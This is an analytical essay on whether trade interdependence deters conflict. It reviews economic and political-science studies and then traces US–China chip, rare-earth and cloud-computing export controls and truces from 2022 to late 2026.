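In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts from 1950 to 2000. They found that two countries were less likely to fight the more they traded with each other, but more likely to fight the more they traded with the rest of the world. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them. The effect of trade was large for countries close together, which also have the most opportunities to fight. Mayer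 and colleagues later based their tariff model on the same approach.

In this account, global trade weakens restraint because states can replace the goods they would lose in a war. At a chokepoint, there is no alternative supplier. A state that could buy food, oil and cars elsewhere during a war might still be unable to buy accelerators. The 2008 finding that openness to global trade weakens restraint should therefore apply less to chips than to almost any other good. This is an inference from the mechanism, because the study measured total trade and did not test separate goods.

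A more basic problem for all such studies is that peace may cause trade, since friendly governments sign trade agreements and hostile ones often restrict trade before they fight. Martin and his co-authors tried several statistical methods to deal with this, and a newer approach uses geography.

In 2019, the economist James Feyrer introduced the idea that cheaper air freight helped trade between some pairs of countries far more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to travel 14,000 kilometres, but an aircraft has to travel less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to their trade. When flying became cheaper, trade grew more between pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, for reasons unrelated to how well their governments got on. Comparing what then happened to the two kinds of pair should separate the effect of trade from the effect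 of good relations.

Ling Feng, Qiuyue Huang, Zhiyuan Li and Christopher Meissner applied this to war. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which Meissner co-wrote, reports that doubling trade between two countries lowered their probability of militarized conflict by roughly 30%. More trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as strategic rivals. The economists found a similar result using a different event, the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia and raised trade between the two regions.

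This is probably the best evidence that trade itself reduces conflict, but the summary does not discuss one weakness. Aircraft also carry people, and if cheap flights brought more tourists, students, investors and diplomats, those contacts could account for some of the peace. The estimated effect of trade would then include the effect of those contacts. The opening of Soviet airspace was also a political decision, made when relations between the blocs were beginning to improve.

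If a pair of states had a 0.45% yearly risk of conflict, a 30% reduction would lower it to about 0.32%, or roughly one fewer conflict every 740 years. That would be very hard to notice in any one relationship, but across all the pairs in the world it would prevent many conflicts.

The 30% figure may not apply to chips, because an average over shoes, grain and machine tools probably misses whatever makes accelerators important to governments. Suppose accelerators made up 2% of the trade between two countries and a ban ended all trade in them. If the estimate held for small changes, the risk of conflict would rise by about 1%, from 0.45% to 0.455% a year. That increase seems oddly small, though it might be right. CSIS makes a similar distinction in policy, warning that broad decoupling would on average make conflict more likely but accepting that narrow efforts to reduce concentration can be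 justified.

### Votes, sanctions and disputes

Wesseler uses the same contrast between air and sea routes, but only to estimate how dependence affects voting in the UN General Assembly. A one-standard-deviation increase in dependence brought two countries' votes closer together by about 0.76 standard deviations, roughly five times the estimate from a simple comparison. Countries that vote alike have fewer military disputes, so Wesseler treats voting as an indirect sign of the risk of conflict.

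There are two reasons to discount this result. First, one of Wesseler's three measures of voting similarity gave the opposite sign. This may be because that measure, unlike the other two, does not correct for votes that match by chance, but Wesseler offers no explanation. Second, a government may vote with its supplier because it fears the consequences of not doing so. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that unequal trade dependence gives the stronger state this kind of leverage. If fear explains the votes, the result shows that coercion works, and resentment could be growing even as the two governments vote alike.

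Wesseler's results for sanctions and disputes are correlations. He averaged dependence over thirty years, so he could not use the air and sea routes, a method that relies on changes over time. Across more than 12,000 pairs of countries between 1987 and 2017, countries that depended more on a partner kept trade sanctions on it for fewer years. For all kinds of sanctions combined, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

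Wesseler's result is about countries that hesitate to sanction suppliers they depend on. It helps explain why a government that needs Chinese minerals might hesitate to sanction China. Chip sanctions usually run from supplier to buyer, as when the United States restricts sales to a country that depends on its chips, and the result gives no reason to expect suppliers to show the same restraint.

Wesseler's results for disputes weaken as the violence increases. Greater dependence went with fewer years of dispute at level 3 and above (coefficient −0.019) and at level 4 and above (−0.014), but the coefficient for full wars was −0.001, indistinguishable from zero. Wesseler suggests that there may have been too few wars to find an effect, or that other concerns outweigh trade by the time leaders are deciding on war. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If it is the second,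 supply chains would be less reliable for preventing an invasion.

It is also a working paper and still has gaps. Wesseler holds each country's domestic production at its 2007 level, so the measure misses factories that opened later, and his list of disputes ends in 2014.

### Which goods matter

Several researchers have split trade by product to see whether trade in some goods does more to restrain states from conflict. Solomon Polachek and Judith McDonald (1992) studied 14 rich countries and found more conflict where imports were easier to replace. This supports the emphasis on substitutability, although rich countries that are mostly allies seldom have serious conflicts. Wesseler also reviews work by Han Dorussen (2006), Cullen Goenner (2010), Rafael Reuveny and Heejoon Kang (1998), Timothy Peterson and Cameron Thies (2012), and Gökçe and colleagues (2021).

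| Study | Period and cases | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuveny and Kang | 1960s to early 1990s, 16 pairs of countries | Ten product groups, and whether trade or conflict changed first | Conflict tended to come first for minerals, fuels and scientific equipment; trade came first somewhat more often for food and machines |
| Dorussen | 1970–1997, pairs of countries worldwide | 12 industries | Trade reduced conflict overall, but less for goods that are easy to seize and for high technology |
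| Goenner | 1962–2000 | Trade by type of good | More conflict with trade in energy, non-ferrous metals and electronics; less with chemicals and arms |
| Peterson and Thies | After the Second World War | Trade in similar goods against trade in different goods | Less conflict where countries sold each other similar goods |
| Gökçe and colleagues | Energy trade between pairs of states | Gas, electricity, coal and oil | Energy trade reduced conflict, gas and electricity more than coal and oil |

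*Source: Wesseler's review.*

Two studies in the table give reason to doubt that trade in chips prevents conflict. Dorussen found that trade in manufactured goods reduced conflict less when the goods were high-technology, and Goenner found that trade in electronics was associated with more conflict.

Goenner explains that chemicals and arms, which reduced conflict in his results, are goods that buyers cannot easily replace. Much of the electronics trade between 1962 and 2000 was in goods like radios and televisions, which several countries could supply. An accelerator that only a few firms can make may be more like a fighter aircraft than a television, and would then be among the goods that reduce conflict. But Goenner also points out that heavy dependence could tempt a state to attack to avoid being dependent in future, so even hard-to-replace goods might increase conflict.

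Chance is another possible explanation. A researcher who tests 12 unrelated product groups, none of which has a real effect, has a 46% chance of finding at least one that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Results for a single product group therefore deserve less confidence than the overall finding on trade, unless other researchers find the same result in different data.

Reuveny and Kang examined whether trade affects conflict or conflict affects trade by testing whether past changes in one help predict later changes in the other. For scientific and control equipment, a category close to chips, conflict tended to predict trade, as one would expect if governments restrict militarily useful goods after relations have deteriorated.

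### Production networks

Trade statistics mostly record what crosses a border between two countries, so it is hard to tell from them that a Taiwanese chip needed a Dutch machine, which needed German mirrors. Demir (2023), in *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, observes that most studies rely on total trade in finished goods, while countries increasingly depend on each other for intermediate goods, the parts and materials used to make other products.

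Demir expects governments to coerce other states with the intermediate goods that are hardest to replace. In 2019, after a South Korean court ruling on wartime compensation, Japan began to require licences for exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea got close to 90% of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chips, from Japan, and its memory makers had no other supplier. The two countries argued over the restrictions but did not go to war. Such dependence could also deter the buyer from attacking the seller, so researchers should expect hard-to-replace inputs to be associated with both more economic coercion and less armed conflict.

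Scholten and Pham (2026), in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, used international crises to test the claim that economic interdependence promotes peace. The study extends the reasoning behind their "silicon testudo" from chips to other strategic goods. It adds a new variable to the usual measures, which a 2023 conference paper with the same title identifies as the internationally sourced inputs of traded goods.

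They use qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher records which conditions each case had, groups the cases by their combination of conditions, and looks for combinations that always or nearly always occur with the outcome. A regression instead estimates how much an outcome changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Three invented crises show how qualitative comparative analysis works.

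| Crisis | Heavy trade between the rivals | Traded goods need foreign inputs | Escalated to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |

Crises A and B both stayed peaceful, although only one of the two pairs of states traded heavily. The researcher can therefore drop heavy trade and keep the simpler statement, called a solution term, that foreign inputs are sufficient for a crisis to stay peaceful. In crisis C, heavy trade alone was not sufficient. No crisis in the table lacked both conditions, so the researcher has to leave that combination open or make an assumption about it.

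Consistency and coverage measure how well a solution term fits the cases. Consistency is the share of cases with the combination that had the expected outcome, here two out of two. If a third crisis with foreign inputs had led to fighting, consistency would fall to two out of three. Coverage is the share of all peaceful outcomes that the term accounts for, here all of them.

The method suits the subject because it can identify effects that trade has only in combination with other conditions. But the researcher must decide where "heavy" trade begins, and moving that threshold can change the answer. With few cases, a single crisis can determine whether a combination of conditions appears in the results. The method also does not produce an effect size that can be compared with the 30% estimate for total trade.

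Scholten and Pham conclude that production networks promote peace "on the whole" and that bringing production home can unintentionally endanger it. Neither the article's abstract nor Pham and Scholten's essay on the study gives the number of crises or the solution terms, both of which readers need to judge how well the study supports this conclusion.

Even with good data, the design would have two problems. First, a study of crises includes only cases in which deterrence has already partly failed. If production networks prevent most crises between closely connected states, the few that still occur will be unusually serious, and the study will underestimate the networks' effect. Second, the study could overestimate that effect by comparing crises from different periods. IGCC's *Reevaluating the Politics of Global Supply Chains* describes the spread of production over many countries as a change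 of the last three decades. Earlier crises will therefore score low on foreign inputs, but they will also differ from later ones in many other ways, such as having occurred during the Cold War. These differences could explain part of any correlation between networks and peace.

The article's case study of relations between Taiwan, China and the United States illustrates how the mechanism might work with chips. It is not a separate test, because that crisis is unresolved.

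### Oil, and whether states fight to seize it

Researchers have studied oil far longer than chips, and their findings at first look contradictory.

In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner measured how far oilfields were from national borders. They found that since the Second World War, neighbours were more likely to come into conflict when one of them had oil, especially if it lay near the border. When both had oil, the risk was higher if one side's fields were much closer to the border than the other's. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of oil producers with other countries, because geology determines where oil lies. However, governments sometimes drew borders with oil in mind, and companies may explore less along borders where they expect trouble.

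In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding looked for major wars that states had started mainly to take oil and found none. Some famous examples, including the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s, turned out to have little to do with oil. Others were minor clashes, or campaigns for oil within wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Second World War. She treats Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as a desperate act by Saddam Hussein, who thought the United States was trying to destroy his government. She argues that conquerors face four obstacles: fighting damages the wells, the population resists, other states punish the conqueror, and oil companies are reluctant to invest.

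Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, nevertheless calls oil a leading cause of war. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), he links between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to at least one of eight ways that oil can lead to war, only one of which is the seizure of oilfields. Oil income can, for example, protect an aggressive leader from opposition at home or pay for rebels in another country. States may also clash over shipping lanes and pipelines, or fight to stop a rival from dominating the oil market, as the United States did after Iraq took Kuwait.

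All three can be right because they explain different things. Caselli and his co-authors count military conflicts between neighbours, which can include the small clashes that Meierding accepts are sometimes about oil. Meierding asks why leaders began major wars, and requires oil to be the main reason. Colgan asks only whether oil contributed, so a war that a government paid for with oil money would count. Meierding need not count that war, and it would give Caselli and his co-authors no information about where the oilfield was. Oil wars are therefore rare under Meierding's definition but common under Colgan's, and the width of Colgan's range suggests that the count depends a lot on judgement.

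Meierding's four obstacles seem greater for chips than for oil, because a foundry depends so much on its engineers and foreign suppliers. Few of Colgan's mechanisms fit chips, because money from chip sales goes largely to private companies and their shareholders, whereas oil money often goes straight to a ruler. The closest match is the fight to prevent domination of the market. A state could go to war to keep a rival from controlling most of the world's advanced chips even if it had no hope of capturing the factories. People who look only for attempts to seize chip factories would miss this motive.

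### Claims at sea

The Issue Correlates of War project, led by the political scientists Paul Hensel and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, records every case its researchers can find in which governments officially disagree over the use of a sea area or access to it, whether or not anyone threatens force. This reduces the bias that comes from studying only famous wars over sea routes.

*Bones of Contention* (2008), by Hensel, Mitchell and two colleagues, compared claims over land, sea and rivers in the Americas and Western Europe. When the stakes were valuable, governments were more likely to threaten or use force, but also more likely to negotiate. *Ruling the Sea* (2014), by Stephen Nemeth, Mitchell and others, examined maritime claims from 1900 to 2001. Members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea started fewer new disputes. Countries that had declared exclusive economic zones, where a coastal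 state controls fishing and drilling, reached agreement more easily.

Many of these maritime claims concern fishing, so they are better evidence of how neighbours divide a sea than of what happens when one state closes a strait. The data also excludes straits that nobody disputed. The effect of law may be more useful for understanding chip disputes. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives ships a right of passage through international straits, so a state that blocks one breaks a known rule, although that does not always stop it. There is no comparable right to buy an accelerator chip, so if agreed rules help keep maritime disputes peaceful, chip disputes lack that protection.

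### Applying the numbers to chips

Suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines choose their customers partly by how much they trust them. ASML, for example, is allowed to sell its EUV machines to foundries in Taiwan and South Korea but not in China. A data set of trade in these goods would therefore show the most dependent buyers at peace with their suppliers, but much of that peace would have come before the sales. The fall in air freight costs cannot be used to isolate the effect of this trade, because licences determine where EUV machines go.

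Almost all of these studies also treat countries two at a time. If China attacked Taiwan, it could lose access to Dutch lithography and American design software as well as Taiwanese chips, but a measure of trade between China and Taiwan would miss the Dutch and American losses. Those losses would depend on decisions by the Dutch and American governments. Scholten and Pham's variable comes closest to capturing them because it counts the foreign inputs in traded goods. But reliance on an input restrains a state only if its leaders expect the seller to withhold it, and no data set records those expectations.

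The data also contain no war over a chip chokepoint, but this is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose a researcher counts ten pairs of states that have faced serious chip restrictions for four years, giving 40 yearly observations without a war. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with zero events is about three divided by the number of observations, or 7.5% a year here. That is more than 16 times the 0.45% that Wesseler reports for conflicts of all sizes. The 40 observations are therefore compatible with chip restrictions having greatly raised the risk of war or reduced it almost to zero. The true upper limit is even higher than 7.5%, because the same few governments appear in most of the pairs and peace in one year is not independent of peace in the year before.

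## The record of chip, mineral and cloud controls, 2022 to 2026

Governments have restricted each other's access to chips and chip materials on this scale for only about four years. That is too short a period for statistical analysis, but every step has a date and most have a stated reason, so we can trace which governments acted, which responded and which held back.

### Moves and replies

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced accelerators and of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia got under the limits by slowing the links between its chips. A year later *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the limits to those slower versions. BIS said it wanted to keep China from making chips for advanced weapons and from buying chips for military AI, according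 to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking machines and 140 companies, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes.

China responded by restricting mineral exports, requiring licences for gallium and germanium from August 2023 and for antimony from September 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after the new American controls, it banned shipments of all three to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies got round it by routing purchases through third countries.

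In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. Some car factories in the United States and Europe then stopped work for lack of magnets. In May the United States blocked sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the block in early July, after China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster.

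The sharpest exchange began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any foreign company that it owns at least half of. Ten days later China announced controls on more rare earths and on foreign-made goods that contain them, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Under its main terms, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its new rare-earth restrictions. Both sides kept most of their older measures, so trade in chips and minerals remained far less free than in early 2022.

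The United States then loosened one of its older controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The seller must show that the sale will not delay any American order. It may send China no more than half as many of these chips as it ships for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The bureau still presumes refusal for more powerful chips.

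On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, BIS released new rules on renting chips abroad and on sales to five countries. China threatened countermeasures the next day. A week later it extended its pause on the minerals ban instead.

The quiet ended on 25 November, when the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 November China put export controls on some advanced robots and their parts, and within hours American officials published a warning to companies about the risks of doing business in China. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the tariff matched a level China had already accepted, but that the United States warned it could double the tariff if trade talks collapsed.

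| Date | Who moved | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Licences for advanced accelerators and chipmaking machines sold to China | Extended in 2023 and 2024 |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, Netherlands | Licences for exports of advanced chipmaking machines | Dutch rules extended in 2024 |
| 1 August 2023 | China | Licences for gallium and germanium | Still required |
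| 17 October 2023 | United States | Tighter chip limits; over 40 more countries covered | Still in force for China |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory, more machines, 140 companies | China replied the next day |
| 3 December 2024 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| 4 April 2025 | China | Licences for seven rare earths | Still required |
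| 29 September 2025 | United States | Affiliates rule | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 | China | More rare earths, and foreign-made goods containing them | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | Both | Busan truce | Extended by two months in September 2026 |
| 15 January 2026 | United States | Case-by-case review for the H200 | More powerful chips still refused by default |
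| 16 November 2026 | United States | Rules on rented chips and on sales to five countries | In force from 19 November |
| 24 November 2026 | China | Longer pause on the minerals ban | Ends on 27 January 2027 |
| 30 November 2026 | China | Controls on advanced robots | American business warning within hours |

### When the truce runs out

Reports give different end dates for the truce because two deadlines apply. The general arrangement, which covers tariffs, the affiliates rule and China's October 2025 rare-earth controls, was originally due to end on 10 November 2026. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10* (2026), says it now runs to 10 January 2027. The pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November 2026. In Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items*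 (2026), the ministry gives the new date as 27 January 2027.

The ministry's dates contradict Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*, which put the end of the minerals pause in November 2027. The deadlines for the pause and the rest of the truce are still 17 days apart, although The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the extension as aligning them. If the truce lapses, China can see which American measures return before it decides whether to restore the ban.

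The minerals pause is also only partial. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and are still barred from supplying the US military.

The US trade representative said that Washington had first considered three to six months for the truce and that Beijing wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Under Copeland's theory, a truce renewed two months at a time does little to reassure a dependent state, because the next cut-off is always close.

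### How a state controls goods made abroad

A machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands and ships to China may still need an American licence. One basis for this is the *de minimis* rule, which applies American export controls to foreign-made goods when their American content exceeds a threshold, usually 25%. A $100 million machine with $20 million of American parts would fall below that threshold, but it would need a licence for sanctioned countries, where the threshold is 10%. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, BIS removed the threshold in December 2024 for certain chipmaking machines bound for advanced production, so a single American component is enough to bring them under the controls.

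Under the foreign direct product rule, American law can also cover a product with no American parts if a company abroad makes it with American software, technology or equipment. Foundries use American tools and their customers use American design software, so the rule reaches practically every advanced chip.

China's rules of October 2025 worked in much the same way, with a far lower threshold. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of its value, which is $10,000 worth of material in a $10 million machine. The rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, and provided for individual review of exports for use in advanced chips. A South Korean memory maker could have needed US permission to sell to China and Chinese permission to sell to anyone else.

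A threshold gives a government only a legal claim over foreign companies. They comply because they would otherwise lose American software or Chinese magnets, so the rule's force depends on how hard those supplies are to replace. A similar rule on Chinese cotton would have little effect, since buyers could find other cotton. China's 0.1% rule might also have been very hard to enforce, because few manufacturers know where the rare earths in every small motor came from. The truce suspended the rule before its main provisions were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so their enforcement was never tested.

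China already dominated rare-earth refining in 2022. By late 2025 it also had laws, modelled closely on American ones, of the kind that Farrell and Newman think a state needs to exploit such dominance.

The affiliates rule extends controls based on who owns a company instead of what a product contains. Previously, a blacklisted company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. The new rule covers a company if blacklisted firms together own at least 50% of it. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of a company owned 30% by one blacklisted firm and 20% by another. A company is not automatically covered if a blacklisted firm controls it through board seats but owns less than half of it.

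### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company that cannot buy an accelerator can rent one in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its program and data over the internet, the chips there train a model, and the company downloads the result. No chip enters China, and for years BIS advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

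Chinese companies used this opening heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

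The rule of November 2026 controls remote access to computing by attaching a condition to the supply of chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, while companies training the largest models use tens of thousands of chips.

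The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its accelerators for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by spreading a customer over several buildings. Suppliers must ask who owns the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. That date falls after both truce deadlines.

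The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The smuggling figure is bound to be rough. Epoch AI, a research group that makes its own estimates, has to rely on indictments and press investigations. In one case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

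If both channels closed completely and China found no replacement, it would have about 61% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If its total were doubling every year, China would still reach any given level, but about nine months late, which is a serious delay in a fast-moving field. The real effect should be smaller because the rule leaves gaps. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, and Chinese companies can still rent from data centres inside the United States.

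The gap for American data centres may help Washington gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Carnegie thinks these companies have preferred data centres in other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. By restricting those alternatives, the rule pushes some of them towards American data centres. In Farrell and Newman's terms, it uses a chokepoint to strengthen a panopticon. It is unclear whether BIS intended this.

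A data centre can end a rental at once, so the new rule resembles the 1941 oil embargo more than the earlier chip controls did, but it affects a much smaller part of China's supply.

BIS now says that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered chips abroad that such a company rented, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This is hard to accept, because in October 2023 BIS was still asking the public how it should deal with cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS later supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that power. China has the better case on whether the restriction is new, which matters because Beijing understood the truce to rule out new restrictions.

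### The Netherlands, Japan and the countries in between

The American rules of 2022 stopped American companies from selling advanced chipmaking machines to China, but Dutch and Japanese competitors could still have taken the orders. Early in 2023 Washington persuaded both governments to join in. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. (China had never received an EUV machine, because the Dutch government had withheld the licence since 2019.)

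The foreign direct product rule strengthened the United States' position in these talks, because Washington could apply American controls to Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments would not write their own. The December 2024 controls exempted allies whose rules the United States considered equivalent. China also put pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Bloomberg reported that Toyota told Japanese officials in 2024 that Beijing might cut off minerals for car production if Japan tightened its controls further.

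The most disruptive case of this kind involved Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of them for cars. The United States had blacklisted its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, so the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 also covered Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that let him block the company's decisions. He said he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive about a week later.

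On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers had small stocks. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop some lines. After the Busan meeting China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The supply problem continued because the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory and the two halves of the company were still fighting over control.

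These are among the cheapest chips in a car, and several other companies make similar ones. But a carmaker has to test and approve each new part before using it, which takes months. This part of the chip industry, which rarely comes up in discussions of AI, was therefore a chokepoint for a few weeks, and companies in Japan, Germany and Mexico that had no part in the dispute were hurt.

The Dutch intervened one day after the affiliates rule, which suggests that Washington prompted them. Karremans denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempted from the blacklist. Karremans may have had his own reasons for intervening and also known what the Americans wanted.

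The November 2026 rule extends this pressure to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the US government regards as likely routes for diverting chips to China. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced accelerators there, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the parties report each month. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies. Only days before the rule, Malaysia had announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

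China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The label does not fit the treatment of China very well, since BIS did not offer to lift the restriction in exchange for anything. It fits the treatment of the five other countries better, because they can expect easier licences if they police their own companies and penalties if they do not.

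### A spiral or mutual restraint

Until October 2025 the record looks a lot like a spiral. China imposed its first minerals controls nine months after the American chip controls, but it replied within one day in December 2024, two days in April 2025 and ten days that October. The measures also grew broader. China began by requiring licences for two metals, then imposed a ban aimed at one country, and later made rules for foreign factories. The United States extended its controls from chips to memory, and then to thousands of companies it had never named.

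Both sides also backed down at times, which would not happen in a pure spiral of escalation. The United States lifted its block on chip design software in July 2025, and both governments shelved their most ambitious rules within five weeks of announcing them. According to the Business Times, the truce was then sustained in part by a tacit bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals.

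The case for mutual restraint rests on how badly each side can hurt the other. The Straits Times cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, quoted by Finance.ua, was confident that the United States could not end its reliance on Chinese rare earths in two months and would have to ask for more. On the American side, David Feith, a former White House official, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Feith supports the controls and may overstate the gap, but Chinese companies' willingness to rent computing power abroad suggests that it is large.

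Events in November 2026 fit this account only in part. The United States issued its new rule 11 days before China's minerals pause was due to end, when China could have retaliated by letting it expire. If American officials had feared the ban as much as the theory requires, they would probably have waited. They may have believed China would not want to spoil the summit, or the decision may have had little to do with China's likely response. The Republican Party had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, had resigned days before. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

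China did hold back, at least on minerals, but it had several reasons to. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and that Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Trump had also helped bring Huang back to Nvidia, which Chinese officials could read as a sign that he still favoured chip sales. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch". The robot controls of 30 November could be a first use of that switch, though they applied to all countries and China cited national security.

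On balance, the record fits a spiral for the first three years and mutual restraint for the year after Busan. The restraint may not last, because it rests on vulnerabilities that both governments are spending money to remove. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says China's priority is to end its reliance on the United States within two to three years. Shares in the Chinese foundry SMIC rose by as much as 9% the day after the November rule, as investors expected more demand for Chinese chips. Trump, meanwhile, was promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce their reliance on any single supplier of minerals.

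Both readings also assume that each government is mainly reacting to the other. A simpler possibility for autumn 2025 is that each side announced a severe measure before the leaders met so that it would have something to trade away. That would explain why both dropped their new rules so readily. It would also mean the escalation was less dangerous than it looked, although such a tactic can easily go wrong if the other side misreads it.

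### Whether armed forces behaved differently

None of these steps led to fighting between the United States and China, and it is hard to find one that clearly changed what their armed forces did. In August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, China broke off several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore the talks in November 2023, a month after BIS tightened the controls.

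The number of Chinese flights near Taiwan does not closely follow the timing of the controls either. Counts based on the Taiwanese defence ministry's daily reports show roughly 1,700 flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2022 and about the same in 2023, the first full year of the chip controls. The number rose above 3,000 in 2024, the year Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, became Taiwan's president. China also held a large exercise around the island in late December 2025, two months into the truce and less than two weeks after the United States announced a big arms sale to Taiwan.

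Military activity did soon follow one set of controls. About a week after the American chip controls of 2 December 2024, China sent an unusually large number of ships into the waters around Taiwan and Japan. But Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had just visited Hawaii and Guam, and China had protested against the trip. The controls may have prompted the deployment, but the trip is a more likely cause.

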